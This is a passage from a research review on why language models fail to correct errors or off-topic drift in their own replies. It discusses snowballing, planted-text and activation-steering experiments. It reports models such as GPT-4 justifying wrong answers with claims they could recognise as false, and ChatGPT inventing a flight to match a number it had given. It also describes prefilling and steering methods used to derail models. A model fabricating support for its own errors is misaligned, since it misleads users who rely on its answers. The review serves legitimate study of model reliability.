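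*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies the independent-error formula to puzzles, with a 5% error rate at each move. It wrongly calls the result an upper bound on success, on the grounds that real errors make further errors more likely and so can only lower the success rate. The formula gives the chance of a run with no errors, and such a run has no earlier error to make a later one more likely. If 5% is the error rate when every move so far is correct, the formula is exact whatever happens after a mistake. If 5% is the average over all moves, clustering of errors makes perfect runs more common. With independent errors, 36% of 20-move runs would be perfect, compared with 95% if every run were either entirely right or entirely wrong.

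The same point limits what accuracy on long tasks can show. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models repetitive tasks with a single correct output and counted the correct outputs. Accuracy fell faster with length than it would if errors were independent. Earlier mistakes in the text can't explain why so few long outputs were perfect, because a perfect output contains no mistakes. Something about the length or the earlier correct steps must have made the later steps harder. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) had found a related effect: two GPT-2 models misestimated the probability of long test sentences by more than their average error per token would predict. So part of what looks like errors accumulating may be due to the difficulty of long text.

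*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) includes a simple equation for the influence of written errors. The chance of failure at each step is a baseline *q* plus a constant *c* times the sum of the failure chances at all earlier steps. If the baseline is the same throughout, this gives

chance of failure at step *t* = *q* × (1 + *c*)^(*t* − 1)

With a baseline of 1% and *c* = 0.1, the chance is 2.4% at step 10, 97% at step 49, and an impossible 107% at step 50. The paper describes the equation as a qualitative approximation that holds only while the probabilities stay below one, and it doesn't estimate *c* from data. The equation also has no term for recovery, so it can't be used to predict whether a flag would stop the rise.

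Arbuzov and colleagues attack a different assumption, that every token matters equally. They argue that most tokens follow easily from the words around them, and that only 5% to 10% are *key tokens* that depend on distant text or on knowledge. In a reply of *n* tokens with *k* key ones, they estimate the chance of success as

(1 − error rate of key tokens)^*k* × (1 − error rate of other tokens)^(*n* − *k*)

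If 45 key tokens in a 500-token reply each have a 1% chance of error and the others never fail, the reply has a 64% chance of success, compared with 0.7% if all 500 tokens had that error rate. Arbuzov and colleagues based this formula on other researchers' findings and haven't fitted it to any set of replies.

Even if they are right, that doesn't help the egg reply much. They count transitions between topics among the key tokens, and they say that after a mistake on a key token "subsequent tokens cohere with the wrong commitment". Moving from eggs to hens is that kind of mistake. On this view, serious errors are rarer than the pessimistic argument suggests, but they tend to last.

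### Can a model recover from its own bad text?

A language model learns from text that people wrote, but when it replies, it has to continue its own text, which may contain mistakes that were absent from its training data. Researchers call the harm this mismatch might cause *exposure bias*. The traditional worry was that small distortions would lead to larger ones as the text went on.

He and colleagues tested this by giving a model either the beginning of a real Wikipedia article or one the model had written itself. If exposure bias were serious, the model should have written much better continuations of the real text. The difference was around 1% on several automatic measures, and it didn't grow as the beginning lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Human ratings showed similarly small gaps, about 1% for quality and 3% for how well the continuation fitted what came before.

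Corrupted beginnings had a larger effect. Replacing 30% of the words in the real beginning with random ones lowered the automatic score by about 10%, and shuffling the words also lowered it. But when the model continued from a shuffled beginning, its later text improved. He and colleagues call this *self-recovery* and suggest that it prevents errors from accumulating.

This result is good evidence against the claim that errors must build up, at least in this kind of model. It may not apply to drift, because the model was a small one trained on Wikipedia, it wasn't answering a question, and the automatic scores measured how closely its writing resembled Wikipedia.

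The samples in He and colleagues' paper suggest that a model can return to fluent writing without returning to its subject. All of them begin with the same prompt about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer. After a jumble of words from the article about him, the model produced a fairly normal sentence about wing commanders and named Headlam. After random words ending in "Canterbury Oxford flagship looks person", it soon produced recognisable sentences again, but they were about "New Canterbury City" and the death of a party vice president. The grammar had mostly recovered, but the model had picked up "Canterbury" from the random words and stopped writing about Headlam. One sample proves little, although He and colleagues say they didn't hand-pick their examples. A chatbot reply that has drifted off topic is already fluent, so this kind of recovery wouldn't bring it back to the topic.

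### A tipping point in one attention head

Neil Johnson and Frank Huo, physicists at George Washington University, propose a more detailed mechanism in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (2025). They study a single *attention head* on its own, with greedy decoding. An attention head collects information from earlier tokens. It compares the latest token with each token so far and takes a weighted average of them all, giving closer matches more weight. A full model contains many such heads along with other components.

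A simplified model reduces a conversation to a few symbols, each with a vector. A is the prompt, B is good content and D is bad content. The next symbol is the one whose vector best matches the weighted average of the vectors so far. In the main example, A matches B better than D, so the reply begins with B. But B matches D slightly better than it matches itself, because D's vector is longer, so each B in the reply moves the balance a little towards D.

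Adding up the contributions shows why the output switches from B to D. Before the software scales the weights to sum to 1, the prompt adds 0.196 in favour of B, and each B adds 0.074 in favour of D. B is still ahead by 0.048 after two Bs, but D is ahead by 0.026 after three, and the output becomes ABBBDDD. D stays ahead once it appears because it matches itself much better than it matches B.

Johnson and Huo's example doesn't include a flag, but the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the effect one could have. The flag in the egg reply included a restatement of the question, "You asked about boiling an egg", which is roughly equivalent to the prompt symbol A appearing again after three Ds. The two As would then contribute 0.37 in favour of B, while the Bs and Ds would contribute 1.19 in favour of D, so the bad content would continue. It would take six restatements in a row to bring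 B back. Repeating the prompt before the reply begins is much more effective. In another of Johnson and Huo's examples, a prompt that contains A twice delays the change until after six Bs instead of three.

They describe the tipping point as "hard-wired" from the moment the reply begins. This is less striking with greedy decoding, which always gives the same reply to the same prompt. With sampling, the timing can vary.

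A real model may not behave like a single attention head. In a later preprint, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) tested six small open models on four prompts. They used each model's own vectors for the prompt and for good and bad answers to predict which way the reply would go. For "Is the Earth flat?" and "Are vaccines dangerous?", the calculation favoured bad content in all six models. For "Is it fun to hurt people?", it did so in three, and the others were too close to call. The predicted timing was only roughly right. For example, GPT-2 was predicted to give one good answer about the Earth but went wrong immediately. For most pairs of model and prompt, the margin of error included no preference, so the evidence comes mainly from the agreement between models.

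Johnson and Huo (2026) report a higher overall figure in their journal article, *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts*, where the formula correctly predicted the type of shift in 94% of non-ambiguous cases across six models. This excludes cases near the boundary, where a prediction would be most useful. They also found that a network's layers amplified the competition between good and bad content by up to 617 times between the first layer and the second-to-last. They call the picture extremely simplified and compare it to using a paper plane to explain aviation.

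These tests concern wrong and harmful answers rather than drift. Johnson and Huo say that B and D could stand for any two kinds of content, including eggs and hens, but they didn't test a change of subject or a reply containing a flag. The February preprint also reports that the other components of a network can make the output alternate between good and bad at higher sampling temperatures, which make less probable tokens more likely. A reply could then return to the question briefly and leave it again without a new cause.

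Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, claim to have proved when a model fails to correct its own errors and when a marker such as "Wait" will help. They use a number ρ for how strongly an error grows as it passes through the model. Their first theorem is that the blind spot arises exactly when ρ is at least 1. Under the second, a marker works exactly when its strength, a number from 0 to 1, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). But when ρ is 1 or more, this threshold is zero or negative, so any marker with a strength above 0 would work. For Llama-3-8B, where they estimate ρ at 1.31, the threshold is −0.13. The proof also derives that the marker must be weaker than the threshold, then states the opposite. Petrova and Vejsiu admit that the threshold is "vacuous" when ρ is 1 or more, and they check the "Wait" result at ρ = 0.95, where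 there is no blind spot to correct under their first theorem.

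## Experiments that place bad text in the model's own reply

Researchers can measure how much earlier text affects a model by prefilling its reply with a mistake or a digression and comparing the result with what the same model writes without it. These experiments don't steer the network, so if the model continues the mistake or digression, the planted text alone must be enough to make it do so.

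### Snowballing

This line of work began with mistakes that models made by themselves. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third asked whether a number was prime, and every number was. Another third asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none had. The rest listed twelve flights and asked whether any series of them led from one city to another, and none did.

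ChatGPT and GPT-4 opened more than 95% of their replies with "Yes" or "No". A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, and Zhang and colleagues argue from earlier theoretical work that this isn't enough to answer hard questions of this kind in a single token. The first word was therefore partly a guess. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong, and GPT-4 got 83% wrong.

Every wrong answer came with a justification. GPT-4 wrote, for example, that 9677 isn't prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, although the product is 9685. When asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly said no. Zhang and colleagues asked the models similar questions about all their wrong answers. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. The researchers call this effect *snowballing*, in which an early mistake leads to further mistakes that the model wouldn't otherwise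 make.

9677 is prime, so if a reply starts by saying that it isn't, any factorisation given in support will be false, and only a retraction can correct the reply. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 retracted its first answer in a small number of cases. In most other cases, it defended the answer with a claim that it could recognise as false.

The follow-up questions may overstate the models' knowledge. All the numbers were prime, so the right answer to "is it divisible by this?" was always "no", and a model that tended to answer "no" would have been right without doing any arithmetic. The same tendency would explain why it had denied that the numbers were prime. It can't explain the flight results, where the models first answered "yes" and then rejected at least 94% of the false claims they had made in support. But ChatGPT rejected only 37% of its false factorisations, so many of those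 errors may have come from a lack of knowledge.

An error in the middle of a reply can also lead to more errors. Telling the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the errors, but some of the reasoning contained new ones. ChatGPT once wrote that there were three flights out of city E, when there were two. It then listed three, adding a nonexistent flight to city C to match the number it had already given. In a separate session, it correctly said that this flight did not exist.

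In the 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues added Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, which rejected 94% of its own false claims. They also tried *beam search* on it, which keeps several candidate replies and chooses the most probable. This could let a reply that began with the right answer end up more probable than one that began with the wrong answer and then justified it, but the average error rate stayed at 67%. When they repeated the main test on the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 available in March 2024, the error rates were still 89% and 76%.

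These models are several generations old, and they failed by answering wrongly rather than by drifting off topic. Zhang and colleagues also didn't swap the wrong first word for the right one while keeping everything else the same, so they couldn't measure how much that word contributed to the failure. Planting text allows a more direct comparison.

### Recognising bad reasoning and recovering from it

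Yang and colleagues planted passages at the start of a reasoning model's thinking and left the thinking unfinished, so the model could still change course in the rest of its thinking or in its final response. Their 2,064 questions came from five collections: AIME 24 and MATH-500 for mathematics, ARC Challenge and GPQA Diamond for science, and HumanEval for programming. They planted four kinds of passage, which the table illustrates using a question about the value of a polynomial at 8.

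| Kind | What the planted passage does | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | Promises to break the problem down, without any content | The researchers combined common filler phrases by hand |
| Irrelevant | Works out what plants make by photosynthesis | A model's thinking about another question |
| Misdirecting | Finds the value of a similar polynomial at 6 | A model's thinking about an altered version of the question |
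| Incorrect | Tackles the right question but arrives at 1/9 instead of 3/56 | A failed attempt by a very small model |

The main tests used five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek made these by training smaller models on the output of R1, its large reasoning model. Some tests also included two other families of reasoning models, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep.

The large models had near-perfect scores at identifying irrelevant passages, but the task was fairly easy because the researchers told each model what kind of fault to look for. The models still tended to start solving the question themselves, so the researchers prefilled their thinking with an opening about judging the reasoning. The large models accepted many of the incorrect solutions, so they weren't just rejecting everything. They were worse at judging an incorrect solution than at solving the same question from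 scratch.

Recovery was much harder. Without planted text, every R1-Distill model solved more than 70% of the questions on average. All four kinds of passage lowered this figure, especially the irrelevant, incorrect and full-length misdirecting ones. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% of its original value, which would take a model from solving 80% of the questions to about 6%.

Smaller models sometimes scored higher than larger ones. Yang and colleagues also cut the irrelevant passages down to their first 10%, 33% or 66%. With only the first 10%, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The other two model families showed a similar trend. The trend weakened as the passages got longer, and model size made little difference when the passages were complete.

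This is surprising because the larger models were better at recognising the same passages as irrelevant. One possible explanation is that they are also better at continuing whatever they are given. A large model may be able to work out where a geometry solution is heading from its first tenth, while a small one may fail to do so and return to the user's question. Researchers could check this by counting how often each model correctly solves the wrong problem.

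### The thirty failures

The 30 successes and 30 failures the researchers read were the 70-billion-parameter model's replies to the shortest irrelevant passages. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed in its thinking that it was working on the wrong question. In 9, it returned to the question only in its final response, and in 5, it reached the right answer by chance. In 28 of the failures, it carried on in the style of the planted passage. In the other 2, it returned to the question but answered it incorrectly.

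Aha moments appeared in 29 of the 30 failures, which shows that a model can keep checking its work without returning to the question. Suppose a user asks about prime numbers and the planted passage starts to calculate the area of a triangle. The model might write "wait", go over the area formula, correct a slip and continue with the triangle. The check may be sound and may even improve the answer about the triangle, but it only compares one line of the geometry with another and doesn't involve the user's message.

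In one successful reply, by contrast, the model compared the passage with the question, writing that the "initial question was about number theory, not geometry". The word "wait" appears in both successful and failed replies, so it's a poor sign of whether the model is about to recover.

None of the 30 failures was a clear case of flag without recovery, because none contained a flag about the drift itself, such as "this isn't the question I was asked". If the model wrote that a step in the triangle calculation was wrong, it flagged an error within the drift, and the drift continued.

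The sample is too small to show that a model recovers whenever it flags the drift. None of the 30 failures the researchers read contained such a flag, but the true share among failures could still be as high as about 10%. Suppose that three quarters of all replies failed. Failures with a flag about the drift could then make up 7.5% of all replies, while successes with one would make up about 13%. In that case, more than a third of these flags would have been followed by failure.

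### The same error in two places

Yang and colleagues' recovery test doesn't show whether it matters that the bad text was in the model's own reply, because a page of geometry might also distract a model if the user pasted it into the question. Tsui addresses this for wrong answers by comparing the same error in the user's message and in the model's reply.

Across 14 open models not using a reasoning mode, the average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning that a model's success rate fell by nearly two-thirds on average when the error was in its own reply. The errors came from three sets of increasing difficulty. The table gives the average share of replies that reached the right answer.

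| Set | Items | Planted error | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | A wrong answer to a trivial question, such as that C comes after A | 91% | 50% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | A mistake that GPT-4.1 introduced into a solution to a school maths problem | 88% | 18% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | A real mistake from a language model's solution to a harder problem | 62% | 20% |

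Neither a lack of knowledge nor the limit on reply length can explain most of the difference. When Tsui quadrupled the length limit for replies to the hardest problems, DeepSeek-V3's success rate rose from 78% to 94% with the error in the user's message, but only from 48% to 51% with the error in its own reply.

Results varied widely around the average, both between models and between types of error. Llama 4 Scout reached the right answer after 98% of the trivial errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with their reasoning mode off, did so after fewer than 1%. Llama 4 Scout's rate fell to 24% for the school maths errors. The blind spot also appeared outside mathematics, averaging 62.8% in four models that Tsui tested on logical deduction and on keeping track of shuffled objects.

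He also tested two closed models from Anthropic. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. When the error was in its own reply, Sonnet 4 reached the right answer less often on the trivial questions (43%) than on the school maths problems (66%).

A short wrong answer may be hard to correct because it already looks like a finished reply. After "The answer is 3", the model is likely to produce the end-of-turn token. When the same words end the user's message, the model has to start a new reply and can object there. Tsui acknowledges that his design always changes the speaker and the position in the conversation together. Part of the blind spot may therefore come from a tendency to stop, whereas a model that drifts keeps writing. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the opposite pattern, with 69% on the trivial questions and 33%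 on school maths.

The formula for the blind spot can also make a small difference look large. On the hardest set, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 18% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 2% when it was in its own reply. That gives a blind spot of 89%, although the rates are only 16 percentage points apart. Sonnet 4 had a smaller blind spot on the trivial questions, 57%, but its two rates were 57 points apart.

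The blind spot score also doesn't measure whether the model flagged the error. Tsui's judge model recorded both whether each reply admitted the mistake and whether it reached the right answer, but the formula uses only the final answer. A model that writes "wait, that's wrong" and then gives another wrong answer gets the same score as one that ends its turn without writing anything. Comparing the judge's two labels would separate these cases. It would also give a count of replies that admit the mistake but still end with a wrong answer, which is very close to flag without recovery.

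### What models learn from finished text

Tsui attributes the blind spot mainly to the lack of correction markers in the examples that developers use to train ordinary chatbots. His counts per example differ widely between training sets:

| Training set | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Five sets for ordinary chat models | 0 | 1 |
| s1K-1.1 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixture-of-Thoughts | 30 | 202 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 170 | 278 |

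The last two sets contain text written by reasoning models. Ordinary examples do show people disagreeing with each other, and Tsui's models used 180% more correction markers on the school maths problems, and 74% more on the hardest set, when the error was the user's than when it was their own.

Zhang and colleagues suspected something similar. They pointed out in 2024 that a person may revise an answer several times while drafting it, but the published text contains only the final version. A model trained on such text learns that earlier sentences are usually right, because the writer has already removed most of the wrong ones.

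The counts alone are weak evidence for this explanation. Reasoning examples are usually much longer than ordinary answers, so they would contain more instances of "but" and "however" even if they corrected nothing. The s1K-1.1 set also has a median count of zero, even though it was made for training reasoning models. Tsui's stronger evidence is that further training on examples containing corrections greatly reduced the blind spot.

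The format of the examples seems to matter too. Qwen3's developers trained the same network to answer with or without thinking first, and the blind spot was still there in the mode without thinking. The network had presumably learned to correct itself while thinking, but this didn't carry over to ordinary replies.

This explanation fits a reply that never admits going off topic better than it fits the egg reply. A model trained on few corrections is unlikely to write "Wait, I'm getting off track". If it does, it has produced the kind of sentence that ordinary training sets lack. Its training might still have included too few examples of what should come next, but a count of markers can't show this, because it doesn't record whether the text after "wait" was any better.

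### Mistakes that invite more mistakes

In Tsui's test, each reply contains one planted error. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes an experiment with many planted errors, spread over the model's earlier replies in a long conversation. The researchers gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user named a word and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

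All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time, but they did much worse over many turns. Even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

To test whether earlier mistakes were part of the cause, the researchers rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's previous totals were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest step, so a wrong total in the history didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. If the history gave the total as 43 when it should have been 40, and the next word was worth 7, then 50 counted as correct.

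Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted mistakes rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Larger models were no less affected, even though they could complete more turns before their first mistake.

In the egg reply, the sentences about hens provide a subject for the next sentence, but a wrong total does not in itself explain why a model would then add 7 incorrectly. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to continue a text in the most likely way, and that a text full of mistakes is likely to contain another. On this view, a model can match the general quality of the earlier text as well as its subject.

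If three corrections in a reply have already failed, a fourth might be more likely to fail too, even if the wrong answers have nothing else in common. The running-total experiment can't show whether this happens, because the planted totals came without any admission that they were wrong. A similar experiment could keep the same mistakes and add an admission after each one.

### What thinking changes

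Models that thought before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes in the running-total task. Tsui also found that reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots. When its own reply contained an error, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in about 5% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 89% with it on.

A negative blind spot means the model did better when the error was in its own reply. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model solved 92% of the school maths problems when the error was in its own reply and 89% when it was in the user's message. Yet Yang and colleagues read 30 failures from this same model. Why did it correct itself so well in one experiment and recover so badly in the other?

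The kind of error probably matters. Reasoning models often go back over a wrong step in a reply, which is the right thing to do when the step is part of a solution to the user's question. But if the whole passage is about another question, the same habit leads the model to carefully check its answer to the wrong question. A model could therefore have almost no blind spot and still drift off topic.

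But the models in Yang and colleagues' experiment also recovered poorly from incorrect solutions to the right question. These passages were harder to deal with than most of Tsui's, because each was a complete attempt that ended in a wrong answer, and the questions were ones that a small model had got wrong at least once in five tries. The amount of bad text may also matter. Full-length misdirecting passages did more damage than their first tenth alone, as one would expect if each further sentence makes the model more likely to continue off topic.

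The location of the bad text could explain why these results differ from those of the running-total task. In that task, the wrong totals were in earlier replies, so the model could start its thinking fresh. Yang and colleagues put the bad text in the thinking itself. If this explanation is right, thinking helps a model resist mistakes made before the thinking starts, but gives much less protection once the thinking itself has gone wrong. A direct test would put the same passage in an earlier reply and in the thinking, using the same model and questions.

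A low blind spot doesn't guarantee good answers. On the hardest set, the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model succeeded only 49% of the time wherever the error was placed, so its blind spot was close to zero.

### How planted text differs from a model's own

Experiments with planted text leave out any other cause of drift, such as an overactive feature, so they may underestimate how long some drifts last.

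They may also overestimate it. In the egg reply, the model begins to answer the question before it drifts from eggs to the related topic of hens. Yang and colleagues' irrelevant passages start on a different question immediately. Such an abrupt change could make a model less likely to return to the original question, because it could indicate that the task itself has changed. But an abrupt change should also be easier to detect than a gradual one. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

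The passages also differ in how natural they are. The irrelevant ones came from R1-Distill models, so their style was close to that of the tested R1-Distill models. The incorrect ones came from a much smaller model, and Tsui's school maths errors came from GPT-4.1. A model that is good at recognising its own style might treat these as someone else's work, even when the chat template marks them as its own.

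The choice of errors matters most for the blind spot. Researchers can plant errors that a model can recognise, but a model often can't recognise the errors it makes unprompted. Tsui therefore describes the 64.5% as a property of his controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use. Models caught far fewer errors when he presented them with ones they had made themselves.

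Yang and colleagues considered studying the reasoning that models produce on their own, which they say would be closer to everyday use. They chose planted passages because it is hard to find every point where natural reasoning goes wrong, or even to define such a point. With a planted passage, the researchers know where it begins and what is wrong with it.

The same method excludes many of the most popular chatbots. Yang and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because neither company lets outsiders write the model's thinking. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released much more capable ones. We can't assume that the newer models are free of the problem, since larger models were sometimes worse at recovering from a short digression.

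## Experiments that push a model off topic while it writes

In the steering experiments by McKenzie and colleagues, the push off topic comes from inside the network and continues while the model writes, whereas a planted passage can affect a reply only as text that the model reads. They call a successful return to the question under this push *endogenous steering resistance*, where "endogenous" means that the return comes from the model rather than from a user's complaint. Their experiment is the closest laboratory version of the egg reply, because the models go off topic, sometimes admit it, and often fail to return to the question.

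### How the experiment worked

The researchers tested five models on 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions, fold a fitted sheet or make a good cup of coffee. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and three of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

For each reply, the researchers chose a latent at random from a filtered list. They removed the 100 latents that were most active when the model answered the same question normally, so that the injected topic would be unrelated to the question. They also removed latents with abstract labels, because models struggle to recognise the effects of these latents as abnormal. For example, a reply about coffee is easier to recognise as off topic if it turns into a Hawaiian tourist itinerary than if it becomes vaguely diplomatic.

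At every token the model wrote, the researchers then changed the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × the latent's direction

The same strength can derail a reply with one latent and barely affect it with another, so the researchers calibrated each latent separately, looking for the strength at which first attempts averaged 30 out of 100. Individual scores were mostly very high or very low. If a good attempt scores 90 and a derailed one 0, an average of 30 means about a third of first attempts were fine and gave the model nothing to flag.

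The judge model was Claude 4.5 Haiku. Each point where it split a reply is called a *restart* and always includes a flag such as "Let me try again". A restart counted as an improvement if the last attempt scored higher than the first. By these rules, the egg reply would be a failed restart, because "Wait, I'm getting off track" opens a second attempt and the sentence about the lamp answers the question no better than the sentences about hens.

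### Probability by body position

In McKenzie and colleagues' main example, the user asks Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability, and the researchers boost a latent labeled "Lists or enumerations of human body positions and poses". The transcript on their project page begins, "There are several ways to calculate probability, depending on the position of the body." The model then describes a standing position in which the reader leans forward with crossed arms and closed eyes and counts how often a "ting" or a "zap" runs through the body. The number of positions in which this happens is supposed to be proportional to the probability of the event. The model next describes a sitting position.

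Then the model writes, "Wait, I made a mistake! These methods are not real", followed by an apology. It writes that probability is a branch of mathematics and starts a new list of methods, beginning with counting the possible outcomes. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75.

Unlike the clean change of subject from eggs to hens, this drift makes the reply both off topic and wrong, so a model could have caught it for either reason. The model keeps using the word "probability" throughout, but the injected topic turns the answer into nonsense. When the model flags the problem, it says the methods are false without mentioning that they are about posture.

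The second attempt is much better, but its score of 75 and stray reference to Snell's law show that it is still not free of the steering. This contradicts *Endogenous Steering Resistance* (Hodgeson, 2026), an essay for the company where most of the researchers work, which describes the new explanation as "completely ignoring the ongoing distraction".

### How often a restart helped

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its 4,877 steered replies (about 360) and gave a better answer after restarting in 3.8% (about 185). In the remaining 175 or so, roughly 3.6% of all the steered replies, the model wrote that something had gone wrong but didn't give a better answer.

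That figure is only a rough estimate of flag without recovery, and it could be too high or too low. A rise from 0 to 10 counts as an improvement, though a user would hardly say the model had returned to the question. A restart after a decent first attempt can easily fail to beat it, even though the reply may have been on topic all along. To measure the pattern directly, the judge would have to score whether the text after the flag stayed on the question until the end.

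The other four models restarted in at most 1.2% of replies and improved in under 1%. When they restarted, they seem to have improved about as often as Llama-3.3-70B, but they restarted too rarely for this comparison to be reliable. Gemma-2-2B, for example, restarted five times in 4,948 replies. Llama-3.3-70B therefore differs from the others in how often it flags the drift, not in how good its second attempts are.

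Without steering, none of the models restarted on these questions, so the steering must have caused the restarts, either directly or through the text it produced.

Restarts might also be a reaction to something peculiar about latents. To check this, the researchers built directions without a sparse autoencoder. They ran the titles of 200 random Wikipedia articles through Llama-3.3-70B, recorded the activations for each title, and subtracted the average. With these directions, the model restarted in 15 of 278 replies (5.4%) and improved in 10 (3.6%, 95% confidence interval 2.0% to 6.5%), close to the original figures. The effect therefore probably doesn't depend on sparse autoencoders, though the true improvement rate with these directions could still be about half or nearly double the original one.

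### Why restarts peak at middling strength

The researchers also varied the strength of the push in ten steps, from far below the calibrated level to far above it. Restarts were most common slightly below that level and rarer on both sides. For a restart to occur, the reply must drift and the model must still be able to write a coherent objection. A stronger push makes drift more likely but a coherent objection less likely.

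As an invented example, suppose a weak push derails 10% of replies and the model flags 20% of those, so 2% of all replies contain a restart. A medium push might derail 60% of replies, and the model might flag 12% of those, or about 7% of all replies. A very strong push might derail every reply, but the model could then flag only 1% of them.

A weak push may have little effect because the network corrects it. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied how the layers of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters treat activations that don't come from real text. They found that the layers draw nearby activations towards certain regions, which they call attracting basins. Artificial activations behaved more like natural ones as they passed through more layers. On this account, steering changes the output when it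 is strong enough to move an activation into another basin, while the network corrects a weaker push without leaving a "wait" or any other trace in the reply. Finlayson and colleagues tested steering towards refusals and towards other languages, so it is unclear whether the same holds for a change of topic in a larger model.

At the strong end, the trouble is that the injected topic crowds out everything else. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked this out for a simplified model in which the steering direction is the average representation of texts about a topic minus the average for other texts. It follows from their set-up that steering multiplies the probability of each token by

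e^(*α* × *M*)

and then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. Here *α* is the steering strength, and *M* measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the token is in texts about the topic than in the others. In this invented example with three words, the push is towards body positions:

| Strength *α* | "chance" (*M* = 0) | "body" (*M* = 1) | "pose" (*M* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
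| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 14% | 84% |
| 6 | 0.05% | 2% | 98% |

The word "body" belongs to the injected topic, but its probability rises and then falls because "pose" has a higher *M* and eventually overtakes every other word. A word's probability grows only while its *M* is above the average *M* of the words the model is then likely to write, and that average keeps rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most tokens rise and then fall in probability in their simplified model, and that words outside the topic peak earlier than words inside it. They also checked their predictions on eleven real language models.

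"Wait" is no more typical of texts about poses than of other texts, so its *M* would be about 0. At a strength of 6, the model would almost never write "wait" or "chance" and would repeat "pose" instead. The formula applies directly only to a push on the final representation. McKenzie and colleagues pushed a middle layer, and later layers can change the effect of that push.

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* describes steered replies from Llama 3.1 8B that fail abruptly, either by repeating themselves or by being cut short. How easily a reply collapsed depended on the behaviour being steered and the direction of the push, as well as its strength. This supports the decision to calibrate each latent separately.

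The sweep used one strength for all latents at each step, so each step pushed some replies into gibberish and hardly affected others. The researchers say this is why restarts peaked at 2.7% in the sweep, compared with 7.4% in the main experiment. The sample was also small, with about 226 replies per step, so the peak was about six restarts, and the highest rate of improved replies, 1.0%, was about two replies.

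Restarts were most successful under somewhat weaker steering, where 83% reportedly led to an improvement. This fits the idea that steering spoils second attempts as well as first ones. But the figure is hard to reconcile with the others. The smallest sample that gives 83% is five improvements out of six restarts, and five improved replies would be 2.2% of 226, more than double the reported peak. Unless the researchers smoothed their curves or counted differently, the percentages can't all be right. The general pattern of few restarts at either extreme is more believable than the exact position of any peak.

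### Turning the steering off

When a steered model writes "wait", it could be reacting to the off-topic text it has already written or to the disturbance in its activations. McKenzie and colleagues separated the two by prefilling. They took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of replies that Llama-3.3-70B wrote under steering, gave them to the same model as the start of its reply, and let it continue with the steering off. For comparison, they ran the model on the same questions with the steering on and nothing prefilled.

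| Condition | Replies | Restarted | Restarts that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering off, 500 characters of drift | 200 | 7.0% | about 95% |
| Steering off, 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% | about 95% |
| Steering off, 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% | about 95% |
| Steering off, 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steering on, nothing prefilled | not reported | 2–3% | about 50% |

With the steering off, the model's activations contained no injected direction, and the only sign of a problem was the off-topic text. The model still restarted, so reading that text is enough to make a model say it has gone off topic. Such an admission is therefore poor evidence that the model has detected something unusual in its own activations.

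Flags were several times more common with the steering off. Steering may well make them rarer, but this comparison doesn't establish that, because the two sets of replies differed in other ways. Every prefilled reply began with drift, while some of the steered replies probably stayed on topic and had nothing to flag. That difference can't explain the gap, since even if a third of the steered replies stayed on topic, the rate among the others would be only 3% to 4.5%. The choice of passages might explain it. The researchers say they took the prefilled passages from episodes of resistance, meaning replies in which the steered model had gone on to catch itself, and such passages may be unusually easy to recognise as off topic. A fair test would switch the steering off halfway through replies chosen without regard to how they ended.

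The 2–3% is also lower than the 7.4% in the main experiment because the researchers could use only questions on which the model had rambled for at least 2,000 characters. This excluded questions on which it had corrected itself early.

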